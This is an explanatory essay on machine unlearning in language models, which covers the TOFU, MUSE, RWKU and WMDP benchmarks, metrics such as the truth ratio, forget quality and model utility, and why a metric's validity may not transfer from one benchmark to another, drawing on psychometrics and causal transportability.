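# Why safety evaluation metrics built on one benchmark often fail to transfer to others

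## Machine unlearning and the benchmarks that test it

In machine unlearning, researchers try to make a trained model lose something it has learned, such as one person's data, the text of a copyrighted book or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They judge these attempts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of data and tasks, and metrics, which are rules for turning a model's behaviour or internal states on a benchmark into a number. They often develop a metric on one benchmark and then rely on it for others.

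*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for unlearning research that includes questions about Carmen Montenegro, a writer of historical fiction whom GPT-4 invented. Suppose a team trains a language model on questions and answers about her, applies an unlearning method, and finds that some metric of remaining knowledge has fallen to the level of a model that never saw her name. The team concludes that the model has forgotten her. A second team then uses the same metric to certify that another model has forgotten Stephen King, or the parts of virology that would help someone make a pathogen. The metric falls again, but the drop may not mean the same thing, because the second model learned from an unknown number of documents and nobody has a copy of it trained without them for comparison.

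In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared twelve unlearning metrics on models whose training history they knew, in tests based on TOFU's invented authors. They wrote that metrics that did well in these tests could be "applied with greater confidence to real-world unlearning scenarios", but warned in an appendix that metrics made for one benchmark "may not directly transfer to another". An earlier comparison of metrics, *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024), also relies on TOFU.

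### What counts as unlearning

Machine unlearning grew largely out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data, and many machine learning researchers take that right to cover models trained on the data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this reading is still disputed. Deleting a model because one person asked would be extreme, and retraining it without their data after every request would cost far too much, so researchers looked for cheaper ways to get the same result.

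Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the formal version. Let D be the training data. The forget set F is the part of D whose influence has to go, and the retain set R is everything else in D. Training from scratch on R alone gives the retain model, Θ_R, which serves as the standard for perfect unlearning. An unlearning procedure starts from the model trained on D and returns an updated model, Θ′. Because training involves chance, each symbol stands for a distribution of possible models, written L(·). Unlearning is exact if L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R), and approximate if

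Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

for some measure of distance Dist and some tolerance τ. The distance may concern the models' parameters or their behaviour, and several choices are reasonable. The comparison with the retain model is the fixed part. It follows that a score of zero on the forget set need not be the goal, since a model that never saw the data may still give partly correct answers.

In practice, few people retrain a language model from scratch. Maini and colleagues fine-tune a finished model, which means training it briefly some more. They do this once with all the invented authors and once with only the retain set. The second run produces their retain model with little compute.

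Even a true retain model has limits as a standard for unlearning. Retraining is often called the "gold standard", a phrase Bogen and colleagues deliberately keep in quotation marks. Because models generalise beyond their training examples, a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still end up with a model that can draw something like him. Erasing the influence of certain documents is therefore a different aim from erasing knowledge of a subject. Achieving the first also achieves the second for Carmen Montenegro, because the forget set is the only source of information about her, but it can fail to do so for almost any real subject.

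Unlearning can mean removing knowledge from a model or only suppressing it, so that the model no longer shows the knowledge but someone could still recover it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, presents suppression as the more pragmatic aim, since complete erasure is hard to guarantee and suppression methods can act on the prompt, the internal states or the output. The two look alike to someone who merely asks questions, because the model doesn't give the answer in either case. The difference appears when someone tries to recover the knowledge. Yoon and colleagues list studies in which a paraphrased question, a little more fine-tuning or quantization (storing the model's weights at lower precision) brought back content that had seemed forgotten.

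Some researchers would restrict the word "unlearning" to the deletion of a precisely specified forget set, and would use other terms for refusal, suppression and the blocking of dangerous topics. By that definition, two of the four benchmarks described below, RWKU and WMDP, do not test unlearning. Their creators still use the word, as does much of the literature.

### The methods that recur

Most of the methods continue training the finished model with a new objective. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse and raises the model's error on the forget set, often wrecking unrelated abilities on the way. Four others come up repeatedly in the evidence on metrics:

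- Gradient difference raises the error on the forget set and at the same time trains the model to keep its error on the retain set low.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and makes them less likely than they were in the original model; according to Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, this slows the collapse typical of gradient ascent.
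- RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, pushes the model's internal activations off course on hazardous text and holds them near their old values on harmless text.
- "I don't know" training teaches the model to answer forget-set questions with some version of "I do not know the answer", while it goes on learning the correct answers for the retain set.

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge any of these methods removes. Yoon and colleagues classify NPO as output suppression, methods like RMU as obfuscation, and "I don't know" training as refusal, and they argue that none of these guarantees a result that matches a retain model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who developed RMU, were more hopeful in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of models treated with a forerunner of RMU, and the classifiers recovered the right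 answers only slightly more often than chance. They took this as a sign that the method had done more than hide the knowledge, though the result is evidence against only one of the ways to recover it.

### Four benchmarks

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. TOFU has 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues gave GPT-4 a birthplace, a birth year, a genre, the parents' professions and other attributes for each author. They did this because GPT-4 had chosen the details itself for a trial set of 50 authors, and most of those authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and had book titles full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". Such patterns could have let a model guess facts it was supposed to know only from fine-tuning. The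 task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest, and further questions about real authors and general facts test whether unlearning damages other knowledge.

TOFU's design imitates the case of a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Maini and colleagues expected deletion requests to come mainly from such people, and they questioned what it would even mean to forget former presidents and pop stars. Applying TOFU results to famous people therefore goes beyond what they set out to model.

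*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has two halves, both built from real text. One uses BBC news articles published after August 2023, and the other uses the Harry Potter novels. The forget sets are much larger than TOFU's, at about 0.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of news and 1.1 million of fiction. The retain set for news is other articles. For the novels it is a fan encyclopedia about the same books, so a method has to erase the novels but keep general knowledge of their world. GPT-4 wrote the questions from excerpts. Although the text is real, the models still learn it by fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues chose a base model older than the articles for the news half, and one whose original training data did not include the novels for the other.

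RWKU, the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark, tests the unlearning of facts that models already know. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) took 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, by page views, and kept only questions that Llama 3 8B could answer. The benchmark has 13,131 test items about these people, and more than half are adversarial, using role play and other tricks to draw the answer out. Another 11,379 items cover closely related subjects that the model should still know after unlearning. RWKU supplies neither a forget set to train on nor a retain set. The user gets a name and a model, and can have the model write texts about the person to train on. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran RWKU on two models as released, on the grounds that teaching them the facts first would defeat the benchmark's intent.

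WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, targets whole fields. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security (some papers still give the preliminary version's count of 4,157). The questions are a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous facts would help attackers. Li and colleagues had specialists write questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, then removed whatever the reviewers judged too sensitive. For unlearning, the developer trains the model on related biology papers and on documents from the code-hosting site GitHub, without access to the questions. WMDP is also used outside unlearning research. The *WMDP* page of Inspect Evals, an open collection of model tests, lists it under safeguards as a measure of hazardous knowledge.

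| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Where the model learned it | Text to train on when unlearning | Retain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Some of 200 invented authors | Fine-tuning | The question-answer pairs | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles; Harry Potter novels | Fine-tuning | The articles and novels | Yes |
| RWKU | Famous people | Original training | None | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous fields | Original training | Related papers and code | No |

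### Scores, rankings and validity

People who say that a result on one benchmark did not hold on another may mean that a method's score changed, that the ranking of methods changed, or that the metric no longer measured the same thing.

The two halves of MUSE, news and novels, show the first two changes at once. Lee and colleagues asked each model questions about the forget set and scored, from 0 to 100, how far its answers overlapped with the correct ones. Before unlearning, the models scored 63.9 on news and 59.4 on the novels. The method Who's Harry Potter steers the model away from the words that a copy trained further on the forget set would favour. It lowered the score to 21.2 on news but only to 55.7 on the novels. NPO combined with training on the retain set lowered it to 54.6 on news and 0.0 on the novels. Which method appears to unlearn better therefore depends on whether the test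 covers news or novels.

The metric may not be at fault, because the base model, the text and the kind of retain set all differ between the two halves. Who's Harry Potter may have left most of the novels' content in place, in which case the metric was right both times. But NPO's zero may reflect general damage to the model. Its score on questions about the retain set fell from 66.9 to 22.8, so it may have lost much of its ability to answer any question, and the overlap score would have counted that loss as forgetting. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

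Comparisons between separate benchmarks are even harder to interpret, because the scoring usually changes along with the data. On RWKU, Jin and colleagues found that gradient ascent and NPO were among the better methods they tried. On TOFU, Dorna and colleagues gave NPO a combined score of 0.15 out of 1, while the top method scored 0.53. They also found that ranking the methods another way could produce a very different order, even on the same benchmark.

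Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended property, in this case the knowledge that remains in the model. A metric can lack validity even when its scores and rankings are stable across benchmarks. For example, if several unlearning methods all work by teaching the model to refuse, some more thoroughly than others, a metric that counts correct answers could rank them in the same order on TOFU and RWKU, with similar scores. Interpreting those scores as evidence that the knowledge was removed would be a mistake on both benchmarks.

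The discussion below is about whether a metric's validity carries over from one benchmark to another. Shifts in scores and rankings are evidence about this. A reversal like the one in MUSE is a reason to examine the metric, and agreement between benchmarks is mildly reassuring. A direct test checks whether the metric can distinguish models known to have the knowledge from models known never to have had it. With TOFU, anyone who can fine-tune a small model can make both kinds in an afternoon. For Stephen King or virology, making a model that never had the knowledge would mean training one from scratch on text with every trace of the subject removed.

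## What it means for a metric's validity to transfer

Anyone who uses an unlearning metric to check whether a model has forgotten what it knew about Stephen King or virology relies on how that metric performed elsewhere. Psychologists have argued about such reliance since the 1950s. They cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly, and schools, clinics and employers use their tests on people and in places that the original studies did not cover. AI researchers have taken most of their vocabulary for benchmark validity from that debate.

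### Constructs and interpretations

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Psychologists need the idea when they have no outside standard that they fully trust. An employer can check a test meant to predict sales against actual sales, but a psychologist with a new anxiety test has no record of people's true anxiety to check it against. The knowledge that remains in a language model is also a construct, because evaluators have to infer it from answers, probabilities and internal activations.

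Cronbach and Meehl illustrated construct validity with an imaginary test X. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is not in dispute, but once a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations become relevant, such as that X measures academic ambition. Further studies then find that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The second result makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Construct validity is the support that such a pattern of results gives to one interpretation of the score. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws connecting a construct to observations and to other constructs its nomological network, and they held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in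 that network.

The network also explains how two tests with nothing in common can measure the same thing. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room in entirely different ways, but a well-supported theory ties both measurements to one quantity. A test about Carmen Montenegro and a test about virology also share no questions, but the theory that would connect them is much less developed. Researchers have no agreed account of how a language model stores a fact, let alone one that covers both facts learned from a few question-answer pairs and facts learned from thousands of documents.

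Validity therefore belongs to the conclusions drawn from a metric rather than to the metric itself. "One does not validate a test," Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "but only a principle for making inferences." *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) turned this into a procedure in which an evaluator writes out every inference and assumption that leads from the responses to the conclusion, then judges how plausible each one is. More ambitious conclusions need more support. "The model answered 5% of these questions correctly" needs hardly any. "The model no longer knows this author" needs evidence that the model was not merely refusing or damaged, and "nobody could recover this knowledge" needs evidence about attackers as well. The same metric and code may support the first two conclusions on TOFU but only the first on WMDP.

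Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes two ways a score can be misinterpreted. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the construct, as when a metric relies on direct questions and misses knowledge that a paraphrase would bring out. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct also affects the score. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading skill, so that poor readers seem to know less than they do. Similarly, a model that refuses to answer can seem to know less than it does.

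Messick considered it a lasting empirical question whether a score keeps its meaning across groups and settings, and he classed this question under generalizability. Experimenters use the term external validity for the corresponding question of whether a finding holds for people, places and conditions outside the study.

Some theorists reject the idea that validity belongs to interpretations. According to *Whose consensus is it anyway*, "validity" can mean either whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, which is a matter of fact, or how well someone can justify an interpretation of the score, which is a judgement. The evidence-based definition used so far is of the second kind. But an evaluator who asks whether a metric still works on a new benchmark usually wants to know whether it measures what it is supposed to measure there, and evidence from the old benchmark may not settle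 that.

### Agreement between different methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observed that every test score depends on both the trait being measured and the method of measuring it. They asked for evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and of discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different traits do not agree too closely. Checking both requires at least two traits and two methods, with all the correlations set out in one matrix.

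They found few such matrices in the literature, and the results were poor. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. A child's score depended far more on the method than on the trait, and a researcher with only the peer ratings could not have noticed this.

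The same check would work for unlearning. Suppose a team has fifty models, some of which have lost knowledge of Stephen King, some of virology, some of both and some of neither, with the two losses independent of each other. The team tests each subject with multiple-choice questions and with free-form answers. If the two multiple-choice scores correlate at 0.8 and the two scores for King at 0.1, the scores depend more on the question format than on what the models know. Agreement between metrics is persuasive only if their methods differ a great deal, because two metrics based on a model's answers will both fall when the model refuses to answer, whatever it knows.

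In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to 56 AI benchmarks and met two difficulties that psychologists face less often. Researchers traditionally assess convergent validity by comparing a new test with a validated one, but few AI benchmarks, if any, have been validated. Benchmark creators also tend to give only a loose description of the concept they want to measure. When two benchmarks with the same label agree only weakly, as safety benchmarks often did in this study, one may be invalid, or they may measure different things that both fit the label.

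### Validity generalization in personnel testing

The largest body of evidence on whether validity transfers comes from hiring, where a test's validity is its correlation with some measure of job performance. For more than fifty years, most personnel psychologists believed in situational specificity, the view that this correlation really differs from one workplace to the next. They had good reason to, since similar tests for similar jobs gave high correlations in some studies and low ones in others. Each employer therefore seemed to need its own study, which matters for economic and legal reasons (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011).

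In 1977 Schmidt and Hunter proposed that the variation was a statistical artefact. The main source is sampling error. If the true correlation is ρ in every workplace and each study covers N workers, the observed correlations still vary from study to study, with a variance of about

(1 − ρ²)² / (N − 1).

*Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods* (Schmidt, Law and colleagues, 1993) gives 0.20 as a typical average correlation. With 65 workers per study, the correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.12 across studies. About a third of the studies would report a correlation below 0.08 or above 0.32, and nearly two thirds would find no statistically significant correlation, even though the test worked equally well everywhere.

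Other artefacts add to this. Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, more so in some companies than in others. Companies also tend to hire high scorers, so a study of their staff covers a narrow range of scores. This range restriction lowers the correlation. Schmidt and Hunter estimated how much variation such artefacts would produce and compared it with the variation researchers had observed. They argued that where little was left over, an employer could use the test in a new setting without a new validation study.

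With improved procedures, Schmidt and colleagues attributed an average of 82% of the variation in validity to artefacts, up from 70%, and named six more artefacts they could not correct for. Most of the field had come to accept that tests of cognitive ability keep some useful validity in new workplaces, but fewer psychologists accepted the stronger claim that validity doesn't vary at all between workplaces for a given job and type of test. To support the stronger claim, Schmidt and colleagues cited two earlier studies of repeated results from a single workplace. If differences between workplaces caused the variation, those results should have agreed, but they varied about as much as results from different workplaces usually do.

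The argument has continued. Lawrence James and two colleagues criticised the methods and conclusions in 1986, and Schmidt, Hunter and colleagues (1988) dismissed the criticism as flawed in *Validity Generalization and Situational Specificity*. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made a more damaging revision in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluding that earlier researchers had corrected too strongly for range restriction. They found that the tests remain useful but predict job performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought, and built on this in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). Their critics reply that the new estimates mostly omit the correction, on the premise that most of the original studies tested people who already had the job. The newer dispute is mainly about how high the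 validity is, and less about whether it carries over, but it depends on a correction that researchers made for decades with incomplete information about the original samples.

An unlearning metric may seem to work on one benchmark and fail on another purely by chance. The optimistic conclusion from personnel psychology is harder to apply to unlearning, because psychologists had many studies of similar tests in similar jobs, whereas unlearning researchers have a handful of benchmarks that differ in almost everything. Cronbach and Meehl discussed a similar problem with a questionnaire that scores people's interests for many occupations. Students with high engineering scores were mostly working as engineers 19 years later. This gave only a little support to the scores for art or management, but if thirty scores had all held up, it would have been unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first.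 A metric that has passed its test only on TOFU is closer to the questionnaire with one confirmed score.

A correlation also doesn't show where to set a pass mark. If everyone in one company scored 20 points higher on the test, the correlation with job performance would stay the same, but a pass mark from another company would let in far too many people.

### Transportability

In the 2010s, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who study causal inference, asked what someone has to assume about two populations before applying a finding from one to the other. They called a finding transportable if, given those assumptions, one can calculate it for the new population using experiments on the old one and only observations of the new one.

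In their best-known example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the treatment in New York, where people are older. Let x be the treatment, y the outcome and z a person's age, and let an asterisk mark New York. If age is the only relevant difference between the cities, the treatment has the same effect in both on people of the same age, and

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

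Here do(x) means that the researchers set the treatment themselves. The formula weights the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population.

The right formula depends on the causes behind the numbers. Suppose z is instead a person's skill in some language, which differs between the cities for reasons unrelated to health and has no bearing on the treatment. Then the Los Angeles result carries over unchanged, and reweighting it would introduce an error, even though the data can look the same as in the previous case.

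A similar calculation can predict a metric's error rate on a new benchmark. Suppose the metric misses remaining knowledge in 2% of small models and 25% of large ones. If 80% of the models on benchmark A are small, it misses remaining knowledge in 6.6% of models overall. If only 20% of the models on benchmark B are small, the rate rises to 20.4%. A team could work this out before testing anything on B, but would have to assume that size is the only difference that matters and that A includes some models of every size found on B.

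This second assumption is a serious obstacle to extending results from TOFU to real knowledge. The relevant z may be how often a fact appeared in training. Each of TOFU's fictitious authors appears in a few question-answer pairs, while Stephen King appears in an enormous number of documents. No group of facts in TOFU appeared that often, so there is nothing to reweight. To extend the result, a team would need a theory of how exposure affects the metric.

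### Four grades of transfer

"Validity is a matter of degree, not all or none," as Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, put it, and people can also mean more or less by its transfer. Take a metric on which a higher score is supposed to indicate more remaining knowledge, and suppose that it works on benchmark A. On benchmark B, any of the following might hold:

- The order carries over: models that have the knowledge still tend to score higher than models that do not.
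- The threshold carries over: the score that separated the two groups on A also separates them on B.
- The scale carries over: an equal difference in score still means an equal difference in knowledge.
- The cause carries over: the score on B goes up or down because of the knowledge, as it did on A, and not because of something else.

The usual measure of ordering is the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of models with the knowledge that score above it against the share of models without the knowledge that do. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

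Suppose that on benchmark A, models with the knowledge average 0.7 and models without it average 0.4, and that scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference in score between two randomly chosen models, one from each group, is then also normally distributed, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Zero is 2.12 standard deviations below that mean, so the model with the knowledge scores higher 98% of the time, and the AUC is 0.98. The natural threshold is 0.55, halfway between the two averages. It is 1.5 standard deviations from each, so it misclassifies 6.7% of the models in each group.

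On benchmark B, both averages are 0.2 lower, perhaps because the questions are harder. The gap between the groups and their spread are the same, so the AUC is still 0.98. But a team that keeps the threshold of 0.55 will conclude that 69% of the models that have the knowledge have forgotten it. On benchmark C, the averages are the same as on A, but the standard deviation is 0.3, so the AUC falls to 0.76.

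| Benchmark | Average with the knowledge | Average without it | Standard deviation | AUC | With the knowledge, but below 0.55 | Without it, but above 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 69% | 0.02% |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 31% | 31% |

A high AUC on a new benchmark is therefore no reason to trust an old threshold. It is safer to infer a high AUC from a threshold that works. If a threshold misclassifies at most 6.7% of each group, the AUC must be at least 0.933², or 0.87, because a model with the knowledge always scores higher than one without it when both are classified correctly. B is also the more dangerous case in practice. A team that had models with and without the knowledge could find a better threshold, 0.35, in minutes, but otherwise it would see only that most models had passed.

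These figures assume an unlimited number of models. With ten of each kind, an AUC whose true value is 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.10, so a result of 0.80 on one benchmark and 0.70 on another is weak evidence that the metric works less well on the second. This is the sampling error that misled personnel psychologists, and AI researchers often ignore it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

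Measuring partial unlearning requires knowing how the score changes with the share of facts a model knows, which cannot be learned by comparing only models that know all the facts with models that know none. Suppose two benchmarks both have A's averages, 0.7 for models that know all the facts and 0.4 for models that know none. If p is the share of facts the model knows, the score is 0.4 + 0.3p on the first benchmark and 0.4 + 0.3p² on the second. A method that removes half the facts lowers the score to 0.55 on the first and 0.475 on the second. Someone who assumed the second score was linear in p would conclude that the method had removed three quarters of the facts. Cronbach and Meehl mention that the thermometer gained credibility partly because its readings were nearly linear in the pressure of a gas. An unlearning metric would need a comparable reference, such as models trained on known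 fractions of the facts.

Even a metric that keeps its order, threshold and scale may fail on the models it is meant for. The calculations above use models that learned the facts and models that did not, and an unlearned model belongs to neither group. Cronbach and Meehl described a similar problem with coaching for intelligence tests. A test score should rise if coaching also improves the pupil's schoolwork, but if coaching raises only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Suppression is the reverse case because it lowers only the test score. A metric can separate trained from untrained models with an AUC of 1 and still give the same score to a model that has learned to refuse and one that never knew the answer.

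*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of validity from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues: a test is valid for a construct if and only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The paper applies this definition to HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to get models to do something harmful. Using the results of 81 models on 398 prompts, it tests whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain which models passed which prompts. A statistical model with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted unseen results with a log-loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.26, against 0.32 for the best statistical model with a single tendency.

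Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models that had the same estimated overall tendency to refuse. On a few prompts, one company's models passed more often than the other's, which psychologists call differential item functioning. Most of these differences disappeared when the models were matched within each type of request, so the overall score probably averaged several tendencies. Even within one benchmark, then, two models can get the same score for different reasons.

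How much of a metric's validity has to transfer depends on the decision. A researcher ranking unlearning methods on a new benchmark needs only the order to transfer, provided that the unlearned models' scores still depend on what they know. A company certifying a model needs a threshold that transfers, and someone claiming that one method removes twice as much knowledge as another needs the scale to transfer. Anyone who expects the knowledge to stay gone after further training needs at least the cause of the scores to transfer, plus evidence about whether the knowledge can be recovered.

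When a metric fails on a new benchmark, the metric may not be at fault. Cronbach and Meehl listed three explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of it. In unlearning, the experiment might be poor because models labelled as not knowing certain facts had been exposed to them during their original training. If the theory is wrong, researchers may need to split one construct into two, as they have split "forgetting" into suppression and removal. Cronbach and Meehl allowed such changes provided that the investigator then tests the new theory on fresh data, since otherwise it may fit only the results that prompted it.

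## What each benchmark's score takes for granted

An evaluator who applied Kane's procedure to the scores on TOFU, MUSE, WMDP and RWKU would find many assumptions that hold only because the benchmark's creators supplied something, such as a retain model, a set of wrong answers or text the model had never seen. A team that wants to use the same score for Stephen King or virology has to find its own versions of these.

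### The truth ratio

Maini and colleagues wanted a number for each TOFU question that would show whether a model still favours the true answer, even if it no longer gives it. They had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same format. For the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the paraphrase names historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers names romance in otherwise identical words. They used a paraphrase because fine-tuning teaches the model one exact wording, which may then have an inflated probability. The truth ratio is

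R = [average of P(w | q)^(1/|w|) over the wrong answers w] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|),

where q is the question, ã is the paraphrase and the bars give an answer's length in tokens. The exponents convert the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers do not score badly just for being long. A low ratio means that the model prefers the truth, and a ratio near 1 means that it has no preference.

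Suppose all the answers to one question are ten tokens long and differ only in the last token, the genre. A model that knows about Montenegro gives the right genre a probability of 0.9 and each wrong genre 0.001. The tokens the answers share cancel out, so R is (0.001 / 0.9)^(1/10), or 0.51. A model that has never seen her name might give each of these genres 0.05, which would make R 1. R is also 1 if unlearning has damaged the model so badly that it gives every genre 0.00001.

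With answers of three tokens, the same knowledge would give a ratio of 0.10, so truth ratios from benchmarks with different answer lengths are not on the same scale. The ratio also needs wrong answers to which a model without the knowledge would assign about the same probability as the right one. Such answers are feasible for invented people, whose attributes Maini and colleagues chose, but much harder to find for King. A model trained without any text about him could still have learned about the film of *The Shining*, and might give horror a higher probability than romance for that reason alone.

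### Forget quality

Even a retain model prefers some answers to others, so Maini and colleagues did not make 1 the target. They compute the truth ratio of every forget-set question for the unlearned model and for the retain model, then compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value x, let F_U(x) and F_R(x) be the shares of questions on which the unlearned model and the retain model have a ratio of at most x. The test uses the largest gap between these shares,

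D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|.

Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value counts as good forgetting, and a value under the usual 0.05 threshold means the test distinguishes the two models.

A test like this gets stricter as the samples grow. With n questions on each side, the gap becomes significant at the 5% level once it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). TOFU's three splits have 20 questions for each author to be forgotten, which gives these values:

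| Share of authors to forget | Questions | Critical gap at 5% | Forget quality if the gap is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (2 authors) | 40 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 5% (10 authors) | 200 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 10% (20 authors) | 400 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

An unlearned model with a gap of 0.15 passes comfortably on the smallest split and fails on the other two. So the threshold does not transfer from one split to another even within TOFU, where the data type, the formula and the kind of retain model stay the same.

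Published results show the kind of decline this would produce. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *TULIP* that NPO's forget quality on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.81 on the 1% split to 0.24 on the 5% split and 0.00 on the 10% split. They conclude that methods like NPO cope badly with larger forget sets. That may be true, but a method that stayed about the same distance from the retain model on every split would show a similar decline. Reporting D next to the p-value would help separate the two explanations.

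In the original experiments with Llama 2 7B, the larger splits brought more unlearning as well as a stricter test. Maini and colleagues gave each method five passes over the forget set. On the 1% split, which has 40 questions, that came to only a handful of updates in batches of 32. Forget quality never rose above 0.01 on that split, while several models scored well on the 5% split.

A high p-value is also weak evidence that the two sets of ratios match, since it means only that the test found no clear difference. The test treats the two sets as independent samples, although both models answer the same questions. When Maini and colleagues compared retain models with one another, all six p-values lay between 0.77 and 0.99. Independent samples from one distribution would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the true false-alarm rate at the 0.05 threshold is probably not 5%.

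Maini and colleagues themselves warn that a model producing gibberish can have good forget quality, because it gives right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities. In *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), for example, RMU reached a forget quality of 0.53 on the 5% split, among the better results, but the model had lost practically all ability to answer other questions.

Forget quality also depends on which wording of the right answer goes into the truth ratio. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.1 8B on the 1% split. They report the logarithm of forget quality, where 0 is the best possible value. It rose from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still reproduced forget-set answers word for word, including that the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist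 and his mother a game developer. When they replaced the paraphrased answers in the truth ratio with the original ones, the value dropped to −31.05.

Cho and colleagues describe these as base-10 logarithms, but 40 questions on each side cannot produce a p-value as small as 10^−31. They are probably natural logarithms, which would make −5.03 a p-value of about 0.007. That would still fail the usual threshold, so a team using that threshold would not have certified this model, but a team comparing methods would have counted the rise from −20.73 as progress.

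As a replacement, Cho and colleagues propose a metric called FADE, which needs no fixed answers. They sample 100 answers to each question from the retain model and 100 from the unlearned model, and compare the probabilities that the two models give them:

FADE = E_retain[log(p_retain / p_unlearned)] + E_unlearned[log(p_unlearned / p_retain)].

The first average is over the retain model's answers and the second over the unlearned model's. The result is 0 if the two models give every answer the same probability. A model that has learned to refuse scores badly, because a retain model usually makes a plausible guess, and the refusing model gives such guesses very low probabilities. By this measure, many unlearning methods left the model further from the retain model than it had been before unlearning. FADE doesn't need reference answers, but it relies on the retain model even more than forget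 quality does, because an evaluator has to sample from it.

### Model utility

TOFU's second main score, model utility, is meant to catch the ruined models that forget quality lets through. It combines three measures on each of three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. The first measure is the probability of the right answer. The second is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the right answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. The third is 1 − R, or 0 if R is greater than 1. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers:

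9 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/m₉).

The harmonic mean keeps one very bad result from disappearing in the average. If eight numbers are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is only 0.30. For the same reason, a small improvement in the lowest numbers can outweigh losses in the others.

Unlearned models sometimes score higher than the model they came from. In *SAGE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied the unlearning method UNDIAL to Llama 3.1 8B on the 5% split, and model utility rose from 0.627 to 0.690. Their separate measure of how much of the retained answers can be recovered from the model fell from 0.992 to 0.508. The model appears to have become more useful while losing much of what it was supposed to keep.

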